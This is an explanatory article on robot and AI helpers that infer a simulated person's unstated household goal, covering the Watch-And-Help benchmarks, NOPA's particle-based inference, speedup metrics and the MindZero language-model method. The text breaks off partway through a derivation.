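# Acting helpfully while unsure of a simulated person's household goal

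## The task: helping a person who has not said what they are doing

In robotics and artificial intelligence, assistance with an unknown goal is the problem of helping another agent finish a chore sooner without being told what the chore is. Suppose a robot sees a person in an apartment open the dishwasher and take out some forks. The person is probably setting a table, but there could be one, two or three places to set, at either the kitchen table or the coffee table. If the robot waits until it is sure, most of the work will already be done, but if it acts too soon, it may create extra work by taking three plates to the coffee table when the person wanted two in the kitchen.

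In much of the earlier work on robot helpers, the robot either was told the goal in advance or operated in very simple surroundings. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) avoided both limits in *NOPA* with a test called Online Watch-And-Help, in which a helper has to work out a chore while assisting with it. NOPA is also the name of the helper they built for the test, and the examples of the forks and the two tables come from their illustrations of it. The test runs in a simulated home, where the same chore can be run twice from the same starting point, once with a helper and once without.

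### The simulated home

The simulated home is VirtualHome-Social. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an extension of an older simulator, VirtualHome, that lets several agents act in one apartment at once. It has seven apartments, and every object in them has a class (such as fork, plate or fridge), a physical state, a position and an index number. An agent can receive camera images or a scene graph, which lists the objects and the spatial relations between them, such as "fork 12 is inside the dishwasher". NOPA uses the graph, so unlike a real robot, it doesn't have to recognise objects in images.

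At each time step, every agent takes one action: walk towards something, open it, grab it or put it down. Agents walk one metre per step, so going to another room takes several steps. On average, an agent has 167 actions to choose from at each step.

A planner that is given the goal controls the simulated person, whom the papers call Alice or the main agent. At each step, it chooses which object to place next using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. It then works backward from that placement to an action the person can take now, has the person take it, and plans again from scratch. If a helper has put a plate where a plate should go, the next plan leaves out that task. Because the search is limited, the simulated person acts sensibly but not perfectly, and sometimes looks through the rooms in an odd order.

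To test whether the planner behaves like a person, Puig and colleagues showed eight people replays of chores, some by the planner and some by human players, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how human the behaviour looked given the goal. The planner averaged 3.38 and the human players 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. With eight raters and thirty tasks, this is modest evidence of likeness. The simulator also lets a human player control the simulated person, which gives a more direct check.

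A goal in this world is a list of object placements. Each entry is a goal predicate with a count. Setting the kitchen table for three with wine glasses looks like this:

ON(plate, kitchentable): 3
ON(fork, kitchentable): 3
ON(wineglass, kitchentable): 3

Any three plates will do, since a predicate specifies only a class of object. The work can be done in any order. The chore is done when the nine objects are on the table, regardless of who put them there or how.

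### From a demonstration to none

In the Watch stage of Watch-And-Help, the first version of the challenge, the helper saw one complete demonstration of the person doing the chore. In the Help stage, it joined the person in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, to do the same chore again as fast as possible. The helper could still misread the demonstration, but it had seen the end result, such as which table the plates were on.

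Online Watch-And-Help addresses online goal inference, which Puig and colleagues named as a next step. The helper sees no demonstration, so at the first step it knows the apartment but nothing about the chore, and it has to learn about the chore while it is under way. The helper's own actions also change the evidence. Once it has fetched a plate, the person no longer needs to, so the person's behaviour stops looking like that of somebody working alone.

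The online version draws its goals from five types of chore. The types exist only to make the goals resemble real housework, and nobody tells the helper which type it is watching.

| Task type | What the goal asks for | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set table | 1 to 3 plates, as many forks, and as many glasses (water or wine), on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Put dishwasher | 3 to 7 objects, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses, in the dishwasher | 315 |
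| Stock fridge | 3 to 7 objects, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings, in the fridge | 315 |
| Prepare meal | 1 to 3 salmon, as many apples, and as many cupcakes or puddings, on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | One remote control, one condiment and one helping of chips, on the coffee table | 1 |

That makes 661 goals. The small counts are products. Three sizes of party, two kinds of glass and two tables give 12, and three sizes, two desserts and three locations give 18. Each 315 counts the ways to choose three to seven objects from four kinds, where repeats are allowed and order does not matter. Choosing *n* objects this way is the same as arranging *n* identical objects and three dividers in a row, which can be done in C(*n*+3, 3) ways. This gives 20 ways for three objects, 35 for four, 56 for five, 84 for six and 120 for seven, which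 add up to 315.

Puig and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how many objects the person needs, which objects, and where they should go. The mix varies by chore. Loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge account for 630 of the 661 goals, about 95%, but in both, the helper knows where the objects go once it knows the chore. Two fridge goals may differ by a single apple, so nearly all the help toward one also serves the other. Table setting has only a dozen goals, but a kitchen-table goal and a coffee-table goal have no finished placements in common. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor guide to how much help a wrong guess will waste.

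When the person takes a fork out of the dishwasher, the list of possible goals shrinks from 661 to the 12 table settings. Only two chores involve forks, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, and a person loading the dishwasher has no reason to take a fork out of it. A second fork rules out a table for one and leaves 8 goals. If the person then puts the forks on the kitchen table, 4 remain, with two or three places and either water glasses or wine glasses. This assumes that the person picks up only what the goal requires, which is roughly true of a planner and less reliably true of people.

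For training, Puig and colleagues recorded 6,000 episodes of the simulated person working alone in five apartments. They also made a small training set of 300 episodes to see how a helper performs with little data. They tested helpers on 100 episodes in two apartments that were not in the training data and averaged the results over three runs. An episode ends when every required object is in place or after 250 steps, whichever comes first.

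Later work does not always follow these rules. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train small language models to name a person's likely goals, using the same challenge with four task types and 16 test episodes. They describe the household as partially observable, whereas the 2023 rules let both agents see everything. Their prompt also gives the model a list of the possible chores. They say they train and test in different apartments, but their appendix lists apartment 3 for both, which may be a slip. Because of these differences, scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

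### The problem in symbols

Formally, Puig and colleagues treat the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action, with no need to consult the past. "Mixed observability" means that one part of the state is in plain view and another part is hidden. Here the visible part is the world state *s*, the position and condition of every object. The hidden part is the person's goal *g*. At each step the helper sees *s* and also the action the person takes, and it picks an action *a* of its own. Write *H* for the history so far, that is, all the states and all the person's actions up to now. The helper's expected reward is then

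R(*s*, *a* | *H*) = Σ P(*g* | *H*) · 1(*s* satisfies *g*) − c(*a*)

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The term 1(*s* satisfies *g*) equals one if the apartment is in the state that goal *g* requires and zero if not. P(*g* | *H*) is the probability that the helper gives to *g* after what it has seen, and c(*a*) is the cost of the helper's action. Suppose the kitchen table is fully set for three, and the helper gives a probability of 0.75 to that being what the person wanted. The first part of the reward is 0.75, and the cost of the action comes off that. A discount factor makes later rewards worth less, so an early finish is better than a late one.

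The formula includes no penalty for irritating the person or for leaving unwanted plates on the coffee table. These count only if they delay the goal or make the helper take extra actions.

The probabilities P(*g* | *H*), taken together over all the goals, are the helper's belief. Bayes' rule gives the way to update them:

P(*g* | *H*) ∝ P(actions | *g*, states) × P(*g*)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has done anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if *g* were the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the helper multiplies the two factors for each goal, then rescales the results to add up to one.

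Suppose the person has one of two goals, setting the kitchen table for three or setting the coffee table for three, and each starts with probability 0.5. The person takes a fork from the dishwasher. Both goals need forks, so the action is equally likely under either and the probabilities don't change. Next the person walks toward the kitchen table. Suppose someone with the kitchen goal would do this with probability 0.9, and someone with the coffee-table goal with probability 0.3, because there are also plates to collect there. Multiplying each goal's probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the kitchen table and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the coffee table. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.75 and 0.25. A second step with the same likelihoods raises the kitchen table's probability to 0.90.

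Multiplying in one action at a time like this assumes that each action depends only on the goal and the current state. Zhang and colleagues write the likelihood over the whole history at once, which allows earlier actions to affect later ones. Both approaches need probabilities like the 0.9 and the 0.3. Getting them requires predicting what a person with each goal would do, which is a lot of work in a home with hundreds of possible goals. For this reason, methods such as NOPA's track only a sample of goals.

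The prior also matters. If all 661 goals start out equally likely, table setting has a prior probability of 12/661, less than 2%. If the five chores start out equally likely, it has a prior probability of 20%. The forks would make the chore clear in either case, but a vaguer clue, such as a walk to the kitchen, would leave helpers with these two priors believing quite different things.

All of this assumes that goal-inference helpers are given the set of possible goals, the link between actions and goals, and a model of how people act, rather than learning them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its framework for proactive robots. These helpers also ignore habit. If a person has coffee every morning at eight, a helper with one general prior for everybody cannot use the time of day to predict it.

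### Measuring the help

The usual score is speedup. It compares the number of steps the person needs alone with the number needed when the helper joins in:

speedup = (steps alone ÷ steps with the helper) − 1

If setting the table takes 100 steps alone and 60 with help, the speedup is 100/60 − 1, or about 0.67, which some papers print as 67%. A speedup of 1 means the chore took half as many steps with help, zero means help made no difference, and a negative number means the chore took more steps with help. At 125 steps with help, for instance, the speedup is −0.2.

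Because the score is a ratio, averaging it can hide the harm done by a reckless helper. Suppose a person has two chores that would each take 100 steps alone. The helper guesses right on one, which then takes 50 steps, a speedup of 1. It guesses wrong on the other and gets in the way, so that chore takes 200 steps, a speedup of −0.5. The average speedup is +0.25, even though the person spent 250 steps on chores that would have taken 200 alone. The step limit also caps the penalty for bad help. If a failed episode counts as 250 steps, a person who needs 100 steps alone can never record a speedup below −0.6. Watch-And-Help reported the success rate alongside the speedup, which makes outright failures visible.

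Some chores leave little room for a helper to save time, so a speedup also needs a reference point. Puig and colleagues therefore ran an oracle helper, which knows the true goal from the start and plans with a hierarchical planner of the same general kind as the simulated person's. Its speedup was 1.29, equivalent to finishing a 100-step chore in about 44 steps. Under the online rules every helper can see the whole apartment, so the oracle's only extra knowledge is the goal, and the gap between its score and the other helpers' scores is mostly due to their not knowing it. A better planner with the same knowledge could beat the oracle, so the oracle's score is not a strict upper limit. In the original Watch-And-Help, where agents saw only part of the apartment, the oracle also knew where everything was.

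## Helping toward one guessed goal

The simplest way for a helper to act on its belief is to pick the most probable goal and plan as if that goal were certain. In the original Watch-And-Help challenge, Puig and colleagues built all their goal-directed helpers this way. In *NOPA*, they used two such helpers as baselines for methods that consider several possible goals.

In Online Watch-And-Help, a neural network called the goal proposal network first compares the apartment's starting state with its present state and estimates which goals are likely. The helper keeps the most likely one, such as putting three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table. It then uses a hierarchical planner like the simulated person's. The upper level picks one placement, such as plate 12 on table 31, and the lower level works backward from that placement to the helper's next action. The helper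 makes a new plan after every step.

The helper and the person plan in the same way, so they can choose the same object. In their slides on the challenge, Puig and colleagues show both agents trying to grab the same fork. When the researchers gave a helper the true goal, they also had it predict the person's next placement and remove it from its own list. The helper that inferred the goal did not do this, so it could waste steps even when it guessed correctly.

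The planner receives the guessed goal without its probability, so it pursues a goal at 0.28 the same way as one at 0.99. The most likely goal can also involve the wrong table. Suppose the person has taken two forks, and the helper assigns a probability of 0.28 to setting the coffee table for two with water glasses. It assigns 0.18 to each of four kitchen-table goals, which differ only in the number of places and the kind of glass. The helper takes plates to the coffee table because that is the most likely single goal, although the probability that the person wants the kitchen table set is 0.72.

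### Fixing the guess or choosing it afresh

The Watch-And-Help helper inferred the goal once, from the demonstration, and kept to it throughout the Help stage. This is reasonable for a helper that has already seen the finished table. Without a demonstration, a guess at the first step is little better than random. In *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues included a helper that draws a goal at random when the episode begins and never changes it.

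If a fixed guess is wrong, nothing the person does can correct it. A helper that has settled on the coffee table will treat every plate the person puts on the kitchen table as one that still needs to be moved. Puig and colleagues point out that the person's corrections are evidence about the goal. When the person takes back something the helper has moved, the helper has probably misread the goal.

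The other version picks the top goal again at every step, so it can recover from an early mistake. Once forks start to appear on the kitchen table, for example, the coffee-table goals lose their lead. But the helper also changes its mind when the evidence barely favours either table. Suppose it has just picked up a plate from a shelf halfway between the two tables, four metres from each. Each table's probability stays close to 0.5, and the lead changes every three steps. The helper walks three metres toward the kitchen table, walks back to the shelf, and then sets off for the kitchen table again. After 30 steps it still hasn't delivered the plate, though it would have put it down after five if it had kept to either guess.

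Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger in a grid-world task, where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to join. A helper that works toward the wrong goal before revising its belief can face large penalties, because it has lost time and may have to undo what it did.

Choosing afresh has another weakness because the goal proposal network receives only the first state and the current one. Puig and colleagues limited its input this way so that a network trained on people working alone would still function once a helper changed the course of events. But comparing two states does not show who moved an object. If the helper puts a plate on the coffee table by mistake, the network may count it as evidence that the person wants plates there, and the helper could become more confident because of its own error.

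### What wrong help costs

Wrong help is least harmful when it wastes only the helper's own steps. If the helper fetches a fourth plate for a table of three and keeps out of the way, the person finishes as quickly as they would have alone. The loss is the useful work the helper could have done instead.

Moving an object away from where the person will look for it also adds steps for the person. Suppose again that the shelf is halfway between the two tables, and that the person is standing at the kitchen table and needs one plate. Fetching it from the shelf takes four steps there, one to grab it, four back and one to put it down, or 10 in all. If the helper has wrongly guessed the goal and carried that plate to the coffee table, eight metres from the kitchen table, the same errand takes 8 + 1 + 8 + 1 = 18 steps, 8 more than before. If the chore takes 100 steps alone and the helper does nothing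 else, it now takes 108, a speedup of about −0.07. If the shelf holds a spare plate that would do, the person can take that one and the errand still takes 10 steps.

Undoing a finished placement is worse. Suppose the person has already taken the 10 steps to put the plate on the kitchen table. The helper moves it to the coffee table, and the person needs 18 steps to bring it back. The person loses 18 steps instead of 8, because they have to do the errand twice and the second trip is longer. A helper with a fixed guess will also move the plate again. If every round adds another 18 steps, the ninth pushes a 100-step chore past the 250-step limit, and the episode counts as a failure.

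A helper can also physically block the person without intending to, as Puig and colleagues saw in the Watch-And-Help experiments. Their planners decided which object to go to but did not plan the path in detail, so they couldn't predict where the other agent would walk. Blocking a doorway might delay the person by a step or two, but a helper that stayed in front of the fridge could hold up every placement that involved it. This can happen even when the helper guesses the goal correctly, but when the guess is wrong, the helper does no useful work to make up for the delay.

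The harm that is hardest for the person to notice is a false belief. In the original challenge, an agent saw only the objects in its own room that were not inside closed containers. The simulated person kept probabilities for where each object might be and revised them when it saw something that contradicted them. If the helper took an apple from a cabinet while the person was elsewhere, the person went on believing the apple was there. In an example from the slides by Puig and colleagues, the person walks back to the cabinet for the missing apple. The walk is wasted, and the person may then have to search the apartment. This can also happen when the helper has the goal right. Both agents see everything in Online Watch-And-Help, so scores from that version leave out a problem that a robot in a real home would cause.

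A helper can also improve the person's beliefs by accident. When it opens a cabinet, the person may see a bottle of wine inside and stop looking for one elsewhere. Puig and colleagues give this as the main reason even a helper that acted at random sometimes shortened the task.

### The first helper experiments

The original Watch-And-Help study provides direct evidence on what happens when a competent planner pursues the wrong goal, although its helpers had seen a demonstration. Puig and colleagues trained the helpers on 1,011 tasks and tested them on two sets of 100, running each test task five times. Each goal in the first set came from a single chore, while each goal in the second combined two, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. The test goals were new combinations of placements, and the helpers worked in two apartments they had not seen in training.

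A neural network took the demonstration as input and estimated a count for each of 30 kinds of placement. On the single-chore set, its precision was 0.85, meaning that about one in seven of the placements it predicted did not belong to the true goal. Its recall was 0.96, meaning that it predicted 96% of the placements that did. A helper that commits to this guess does unwanted work when a prediction is false, whereas a missed placement only leaves that work to the person. When the network was given only the end of the demonstration, precision fell to 0.79 and recall to 0.75, so the person's actions were more informative than the final scene alone.

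The helpers differed in how they turned the inferred goal into actions.

| Helper | Chooses the next placement by | Carries it out by | Result on single-chore goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Tree search | Backward planning | Effective help |
| Hybrid | A learned policy | Backward planning | Effective help |
| Learned | The same learned policy | A second learned policy | No better than random actions |
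| Random | No choice of placement | Random actions | No significant difference from the person alone |

Puig and colleagues trained the hybrid helper's policy by rewarding it whenever either agent completed a required placement and giving it a small penalty for each step. The policy learned to choose sensible placements. The fully learned helper used the same policy, so its failure came from the lower level. That level usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it where it belonged, so knowing the goal was of little use.

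The planning helper, by contrast, was good at finishing placements, but Puig and colleagues found that it became counterproductive when they gave it a random goal, often undoing what the person had achieved. Conflicts appeared in 40% of episodes overall and in 65% of those where the person was putting groceries away or preparing a meal. The rate was probably higher for those chores because they share objects. All seven foods and drinks on the fridge list are also on the meal list, so a helper pursuing the wrong chore would try to put the same apple in a different place.

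The network guessed goals less accurately on the mixed-chore set. Its recall fell to 0.64 and its precision to 0.68, so about a third of its predicted placements were wrong. With the planning helper, the average speedup was still 0.21, equivalent to cutting a 100-step chore to about 83 steps. But the person succeeded in 95.4% of runs alone and in only 88.6% with help. Over 500 runs, that means the person ran out of time 23 times without the helper and 57 times with it. Puig and colleagues attribute the decline from the single-chore set to poorer goal recognition.

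### Human players and the wine glass

To see whether these results depended on the simulated person, Puig and colleagues replaced it with human players. Six people first did 30 of the test tasks alone as a baseline. They needed slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not significant. Twelve people then completed 90 trials on the same tasks, each time with one of three helpers: the planning helper, the hybrid, or the planning helper with a random goal. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how well the helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it.

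With human players, the helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and the ratings agreed with the measured performance. The planning and hybrid helpers' scores did not differ significantly between human players and the simulated person, but with 30 tasks per comparison, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The random-goal helper did significantly better with human players, who completed more of the tasks.

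In one episode, the person wanted a wine glass on the dinner table, but the helper's goal was to put it in the dishwasher. When the planner controlled the person, the two agents kept moving the glass back and forth. When a human player controlled the person, the player left the glass alone, put everything else on the table, and returned to the glass at the end. The task then counted as a success.

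The player's tactic was sensible, but it also worked because the episode ended once the glass was on the table, before the helper could take it away again. In a real kitchen, the robot would still be there and could remove the glass. The result shows that people can work around a helper with the wrong goal, but not that they would end up with the table they wanted.

### The case for committing

Despite these drawbacks, committing to one goal has advantages, the first of which is that it takes little computation. The planner in Watch-And-Help took an average of 0.05 seconds to make a new plan, and the simulator ran at ten actions a second, so a helper with one goal could make a new plan before every action. At the same rate, planning separately for 20 possible goals would take a second. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe planning for each of many hypotheses as slow and computationally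 demanding.

A fixed guess also produces steady plans. The helper picks up a plate, carries it to a table and puts it down, which saves the person a trip if the guess is right. Even when the guess is wrong, a steady helper may be easier to work around. The player with the wine glass could see what the helper was trying to do and plan accordingly, which would have been harder if the helper had changed its target every few steps. The version that picks again becomes just as steady once one goal is clearly more likely than the others. Other designs wait a set number of steps before committing to a goal, or wait until confidence in one goal passes a threshold.

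How much committing risks depends on how many goals there are and how different they are. In the example with the shelf, a correct guess saves the person the whole 10-step errand, and a wrong one costs 8 extra steps. With two equally likely tables, the expected saving from moving one plate is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 step

so even a coin toss comes out slightly ahead of standing idle, if the helper's own steps cost nothing and it never undoes a placement. With a third table, equally likely and just as far away, a guess has one chance in three of being right, and the expected result is a loss of 2 steps. Evidence shifts the balance quickly. If one of two tables has a probability of 0.75, the expected saving rises to 5.5 steps. Little is at stake, by contrast, between two fridge goals that differ by a single apple.

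Helping toward one guessed goal works only as well as the helper predicts that goal. In *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues found that considering several possible goals gave better help than using only the most likely one, and that the advantage was larger when they trained the goal proposal network on fewer episodes. Committing to one goal therefore suits a helper with a good predictor and few possible goals. It is riskiest in the first few steps of an unfamiliar chore, when help could save the most time.

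The need to save computation has also become a weaker reason to guess only one goal since these experiments. Zhang and colleagues train a small model by using planners or language models to score its guesses. After training, the model can output several possible goals, with a probability for each, in a single pass.

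## Keeping several possible goals up to date

A helper that tracks several possible goals needs a way to propose goals and drop those the person's actions contradict. NOPA does this by combining two older methods, a neural network and inverse planning. The network, trained on past chores, proposes likely goals quickly but is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Inverse planning infers a goal by checking which goals would make a planner act as the person did. It often handles unfamiliar situations better, because a planner can work out sensible behaviour in a situation nobody has recorded. But it is slow when there are hundreds of goals to plan for, so Puig and colleagues use it to check only the few goals the network picks.

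### How NOPA proposes and rejects goals

NOPA stores its belief as a set of at most 20 particles. A particle is one concrete hypothesis, made up of a goal and a predicted plan for the person's next 15 steps. One particle might pair "three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table" with a plan that starts at the dishwasher. At every time step, the helper goes through this routine:

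1. If it has particles from the last 15 steps, it looks for the person's latest action in each particle's plan. It keeps the particles whose plans contain the action and deletes the others.
2. If any particles survive, it adds one to a step counter, and the update is finished.
3. If none survive, or the 15 steps are up, it draws 20 new goals from the goal proposal network.
4. For each new goal, it runs a tree search from the present state to predict the person's next 15 steps, and stores the goal and the plan as a new particle.
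5. It sets the counter back to zero.

At the start of an episode there are no particles, so the helper begins by drawing goals.

The goal proposal network is small, with intermediate layers of 100 and 128 units. Its input has one row for each of 136 kinds of placement, and each row records how much the count of that placement has changed since the episode began. The network outputs probabilities over goals. The helper samples its 20 goals from these probabilities, so a goal with a probability of 0.3 is drawn about six times. The tree search is also partly random, so the six copies can have different plans for the person. This lets the helper allow for several ways of doing the same chore, such as fetching the forks first or the plates first.

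All surviving particles count equally. If eight are left and the plates go on the kitchen table in six of them, the helper gives that placement a probability of 0.75. A separate planner then uses these probabilities to choose what to do.

The routine saves planning time because looking up an action in a stored plan takes almost no time. Only a new draw requires searches. At the earlier estimate of one second for 20 plans, a batch that lasts its full term averages about 0.06 seconds of planning per step. If the person does something unexpected at every step, planning takes the full second each time.

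The routine also loses information. After 15 steps, the helper discards the surviving goals and the evidence gained from their survival. The new goals depend only on how object placements have changed, and walking across the room empty-handed changes none of them. The helper also doesn't check a new batch against the action that ruled out the last of the old one. If that action moved no object, the network can propose the same 20 goals again. The walk still has some effect on what the helper expects next, because the new plans start from where the person now stands.

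### A table for three, step by step

In one successful episode described by Puig and colleagues, the person's goal is to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2, the helper has seen the person walk toward the dishwasher. Apples and salmon are nearby but not in the dishwasher, and the planner predicts that someone who wanted them would have gone to them instead, so NOPA rejects the particles whose goals involve these foods. Every meal goal includes both salmon and apples, and every fridge goal consists entirely of food, so the walk counts against most or all of 333 of the 661 possible goals. It doesn't show how many places the person wants to set, or at which table.

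At step 8, the person takes a fork. In every surviving particle, the person is now setting a table for at least one. The helper, idle until now, sets off at the next step to fetch a plate. It still doesn't know which table the plate is for, but every table setting needs one.

At step 10, the person walks to the kitchen table, which removes the helper's remaining uncertainty about the location. The helper takes longer to learn how many place settings the person wants, because someone who wants three starts in the same way as someone who wants one. Its estimate rises only as the person takes out more cutlery and crockery, so the helper avoids picking up objects that nobody needs.

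The certainty at step 10 means that all the surviving particles agree, which can happen by chance when there are few of them. Suppose the evidence leaves a probability of 0.1 for the coffee table, and eight particles are left. If each is an independent draw from the correct belief, all eight will specify the kitchen table with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The helper would then give the coffee table a probability of zero instead of 0.1. In this episode the kitchen table was the right answer, so the early certainty did no harm.

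### Rejection instead of weights

With enough particles, deleting those whose plans don't contain the observed action gives nearly the same answer as Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the two tables were equally likely, and the walk to the kitchen table had a likelihood of 0.9 under the kitchen-table goal and 0.3 under the coffee-table goal. If the helper has ten particles for each goal and their plans reflect these probabilities, the walk appears in nine of the kitchen-table plans and three of the coffee-table plans. Rejection keeps those twelve particles, so the goals' probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as under Bayes' rule. The network's probabilities act as the prior, and the share of a goal's plans that contain the action acts as the likelihood.

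Twenty particles are too few to give each of many goals ten plans. An unlikely goal has one particle at most, so a single predicted plan decides whether the goal stays in the set. Suppose the person does have that goal, and each of their actions independently has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the plan. The particle then has a probability of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, of lasting the full 15 steps, and no particles are added during those steps. If only one particle is left, the helper gives its goal a probability of 1 and is again relying on a single guess, possibly because of chance in the sampling.

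The check in the published algorithm requires the action to appear somewhere in the plan, but not necessarily at the same step. A person who takes the forks before the plates still matches a plan that puts the plates first, provided both fall within the 15 steps.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, about a person's goal and plan. After each observation, the method multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation if the guess were right. Because the method allows for errors in what the observer sees, a mismatch can shrink a weight without reducing it to zero. A goal that fits badly for two steps can therefore recover if it fits well for the next ten.

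A few weighted particles can end up with nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, usually calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Twenty particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 20. If one particle has a weight of 0.9 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.1, it is about 1.2, so the set is hardly more informative than a single guess. When the effective sample size falls too low, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues resample, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

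They then apply a step called rejuvenation, which proposes changes to the particles. A change may replace the goal with one that looks close to completion in the present state, or keep the goal and replace the plan from about the moment when the person stopped following it. The method accepts or rejects each change based partly on how well the new version explains everything observed so far. A goal that was dropped early can return this way. NOPA can also bring back a dropped goal, but only with a new batch, and it doesn't test that goal against the person's earlier actions.

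Another way to soften the judgment is to give probabilities to the actions themselves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses the same division of labour as NOPA, with quick proposals and a Bayesian check, in a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks. When the agent puts *i* on *n*, for instance, "pink" becomes a candidate. To check candidates, the method assumes that agents choose better actions more often but not always:

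P(*a*) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) measures how good action *a* is for reaching the goal, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose a person can fetch a plate from a near cabinet in 10 steps or from a far one in 12, and *Q* is minus the number of steps. With β at 0.5, the person picks the near cabinet with probability 0.73 and the far one with probability 0.27. With β at 2, the probability of picking the near cabinet rises to 0.98. Going to the far cabinet therefore counts more strongly against the plate goal when the helper assumes a higher β. NOPA would instead remove any particle whose plan visits only the near cabinet.

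NOPA's yes-or-no check takes little compute because it doesn't estimate how probable each action was. Puig and colleagues wanted inference quick enough for prompt help, and a helper mainly needs to know which objects are worth fetching. Small errors in the probabilities often don't change which objects those are. They matter most when two destinations are almost equally likely, because a slight change in the belief can then change where the helper puts a plate.

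### A planner in place of a person

The 15-step plans come from the same built-in planner that controls the simulated person in most of the tests, so the helper's model of the person is almost exactly right, apart from the randomness of the search. Puig and colleagues can make the predicted person more or less rational by changing how many continuations the search tries and how far ahead it looks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further by using limited planning to help explain the agent's actions. Their simulated agent plans until a randomly chosen search budget runs out, carries out a partial plan and then plans again. This agent sometimes has to turn back, so the observer doesn't take every detour as a sign of a different goal.

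People also do things that no plan for the chore would include. Someone setting the table may stop to drink a glass of water, which can delete every particle at once. This does limited damage because the helper immediately draws 20 new goals. An unrelated action does more damage if it happens to fit a wrong goal. If the person picks up an apple to eat, the table-setting particles are deleted and only the fridge particles, if there are any, remain. Picking up the next fork would probably delete those too, but by then the helper may have set off to fetch food. Graded weights would have made table setting less likely without eliminating it.

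The plans also cover only what the person will do, and the helper doesn't revise them when it changes the apartment itself. Suppose the correct particle predicts that the person will fetch plate 12, but the helper fetches it first. The person now goes for plate 15, which isn't in the plan, so the helper deletes the correct goal. This follows from the published algorithm, but Puig and colleagues did not measure how often it happens. The helper could avoid it by making new plans after each of its own placements, but this would require up to 20 more searches.

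### When the helper's work looks like the person's

NOPA draws its goals from the same two-state network that can wrongly count a helper's own placements as the person's progress. Puig and colleagues did not test NOPA for this error, so its size is unknown, but it could enter each time NOPA draws goals. Between draws, only the person's actions decide which particles survive. If the helper takes a plate to the coffee table, the plate adds no support to the coffee-table goals until the next draw.

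More of the new goals drawn at that point will probably involve the coffee table. If the person then carries forks to the kitchen table, the check will remove most of these goals, so a mistake about the location should not last long.

A mistake about the number of places could last longer. Suppose the person wants to set the kitchen table for two, but the helper has brought a third plate, so the network now rates a table for three as more likely. The person then fetches two forks and two glasses, which a table for three would also need. Their actions don't contradict the wrong goal until they fail to fetch a third fork, and by then the chore is finished. The harm is probably small, because an extra plate mostly wastes the helper's time.

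One remedy would be to leave the helper's own moves out of the network's input. The input might then show three forks on the table and no plates, but that could also happen when a person works alone and starts with the forks. Running the same episodes with and without this change would show how much the helper's own moves distort its estimate of the goal.

### Training a language model to list the goals

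MindZero, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses a language model to propose the person's possible goals. In the household version, the model receives a written description of the apartment, the person's key actions so far and the next action. It outputs ten possible goals, each consisting of a type of chore, a list of objects with counts, a destination and a probability. The prompt includes hints that the person keeps to one type of chore and takes everything to one place, along with an instruction to vary both the objects and their numbers across the goals.

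In one sample prompt, the person is empty-handed and has just started walking toward a kitchen cabinet. Some cabinets hold forks and glasses, and another holds two bottles of condiment, so the walk could be the start of any of several chores. A useful answer would spread its probabilities over these chores and narrow them down as the person picks things up.

Training doesn't require labels giving the person's true goal. For each recorded moment, the model writes 32 answers, and a scoring procedure rates each answer by how well the goals it proposes explain what the person did. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then makes answers that scored well relative to the others more likely and those that scored poorly less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this self-supervised reinforcement learning because the reward comes only from the person's behaviour and the model's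 own answers.

For an answer with goals *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the reward is

R = Σ *q*ᵢ [log P(actions | *g*ᵢ, states) + log P(*g*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

The first term in the brackets is the likelihood of the observed actions. It lowers the score of goals that don't explain those actions, such as stocking the fridge when the person has been taking out forks.

If goals were scored by likelihood alone, a goal that includes every object in the apartment would score well, because almost anything the person picks up would fit it. The second term, the prior, prevents this by giving implausible goals a low score whatever the person does. Implausible goals include putting an apple in the dishwasher and setting a table with very different numbers of plates and forks.

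The last part of the formula is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are evenly spread and zero when one goal has all of it. On their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe its purpose as discouraging early collapse, meaning that the model becomes sure of one goal too soon. The example with the two tables shows why the formula needs it. With the same priors and likelihoods as before, and using natural logarithms, the rewards are:

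| Probability given to the kitchen table | Reward without entropy | Reward with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.35 | −0.65 |
| 0.75 | −1.07 | −0.51 |
| 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With the entropy term, the best answer gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.75, which matches Bayes' rule. If the term is removed, the best answer becomes complete certainty about the kitchen table, even though the coffee table still has a one-in-four chance.

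This holds for any list of distinct goals. Write *w*ᵢ for the likelihood of goal *i* times its prior, and *Z* for the sum of the *w*ᵢ over the list. The reward is then

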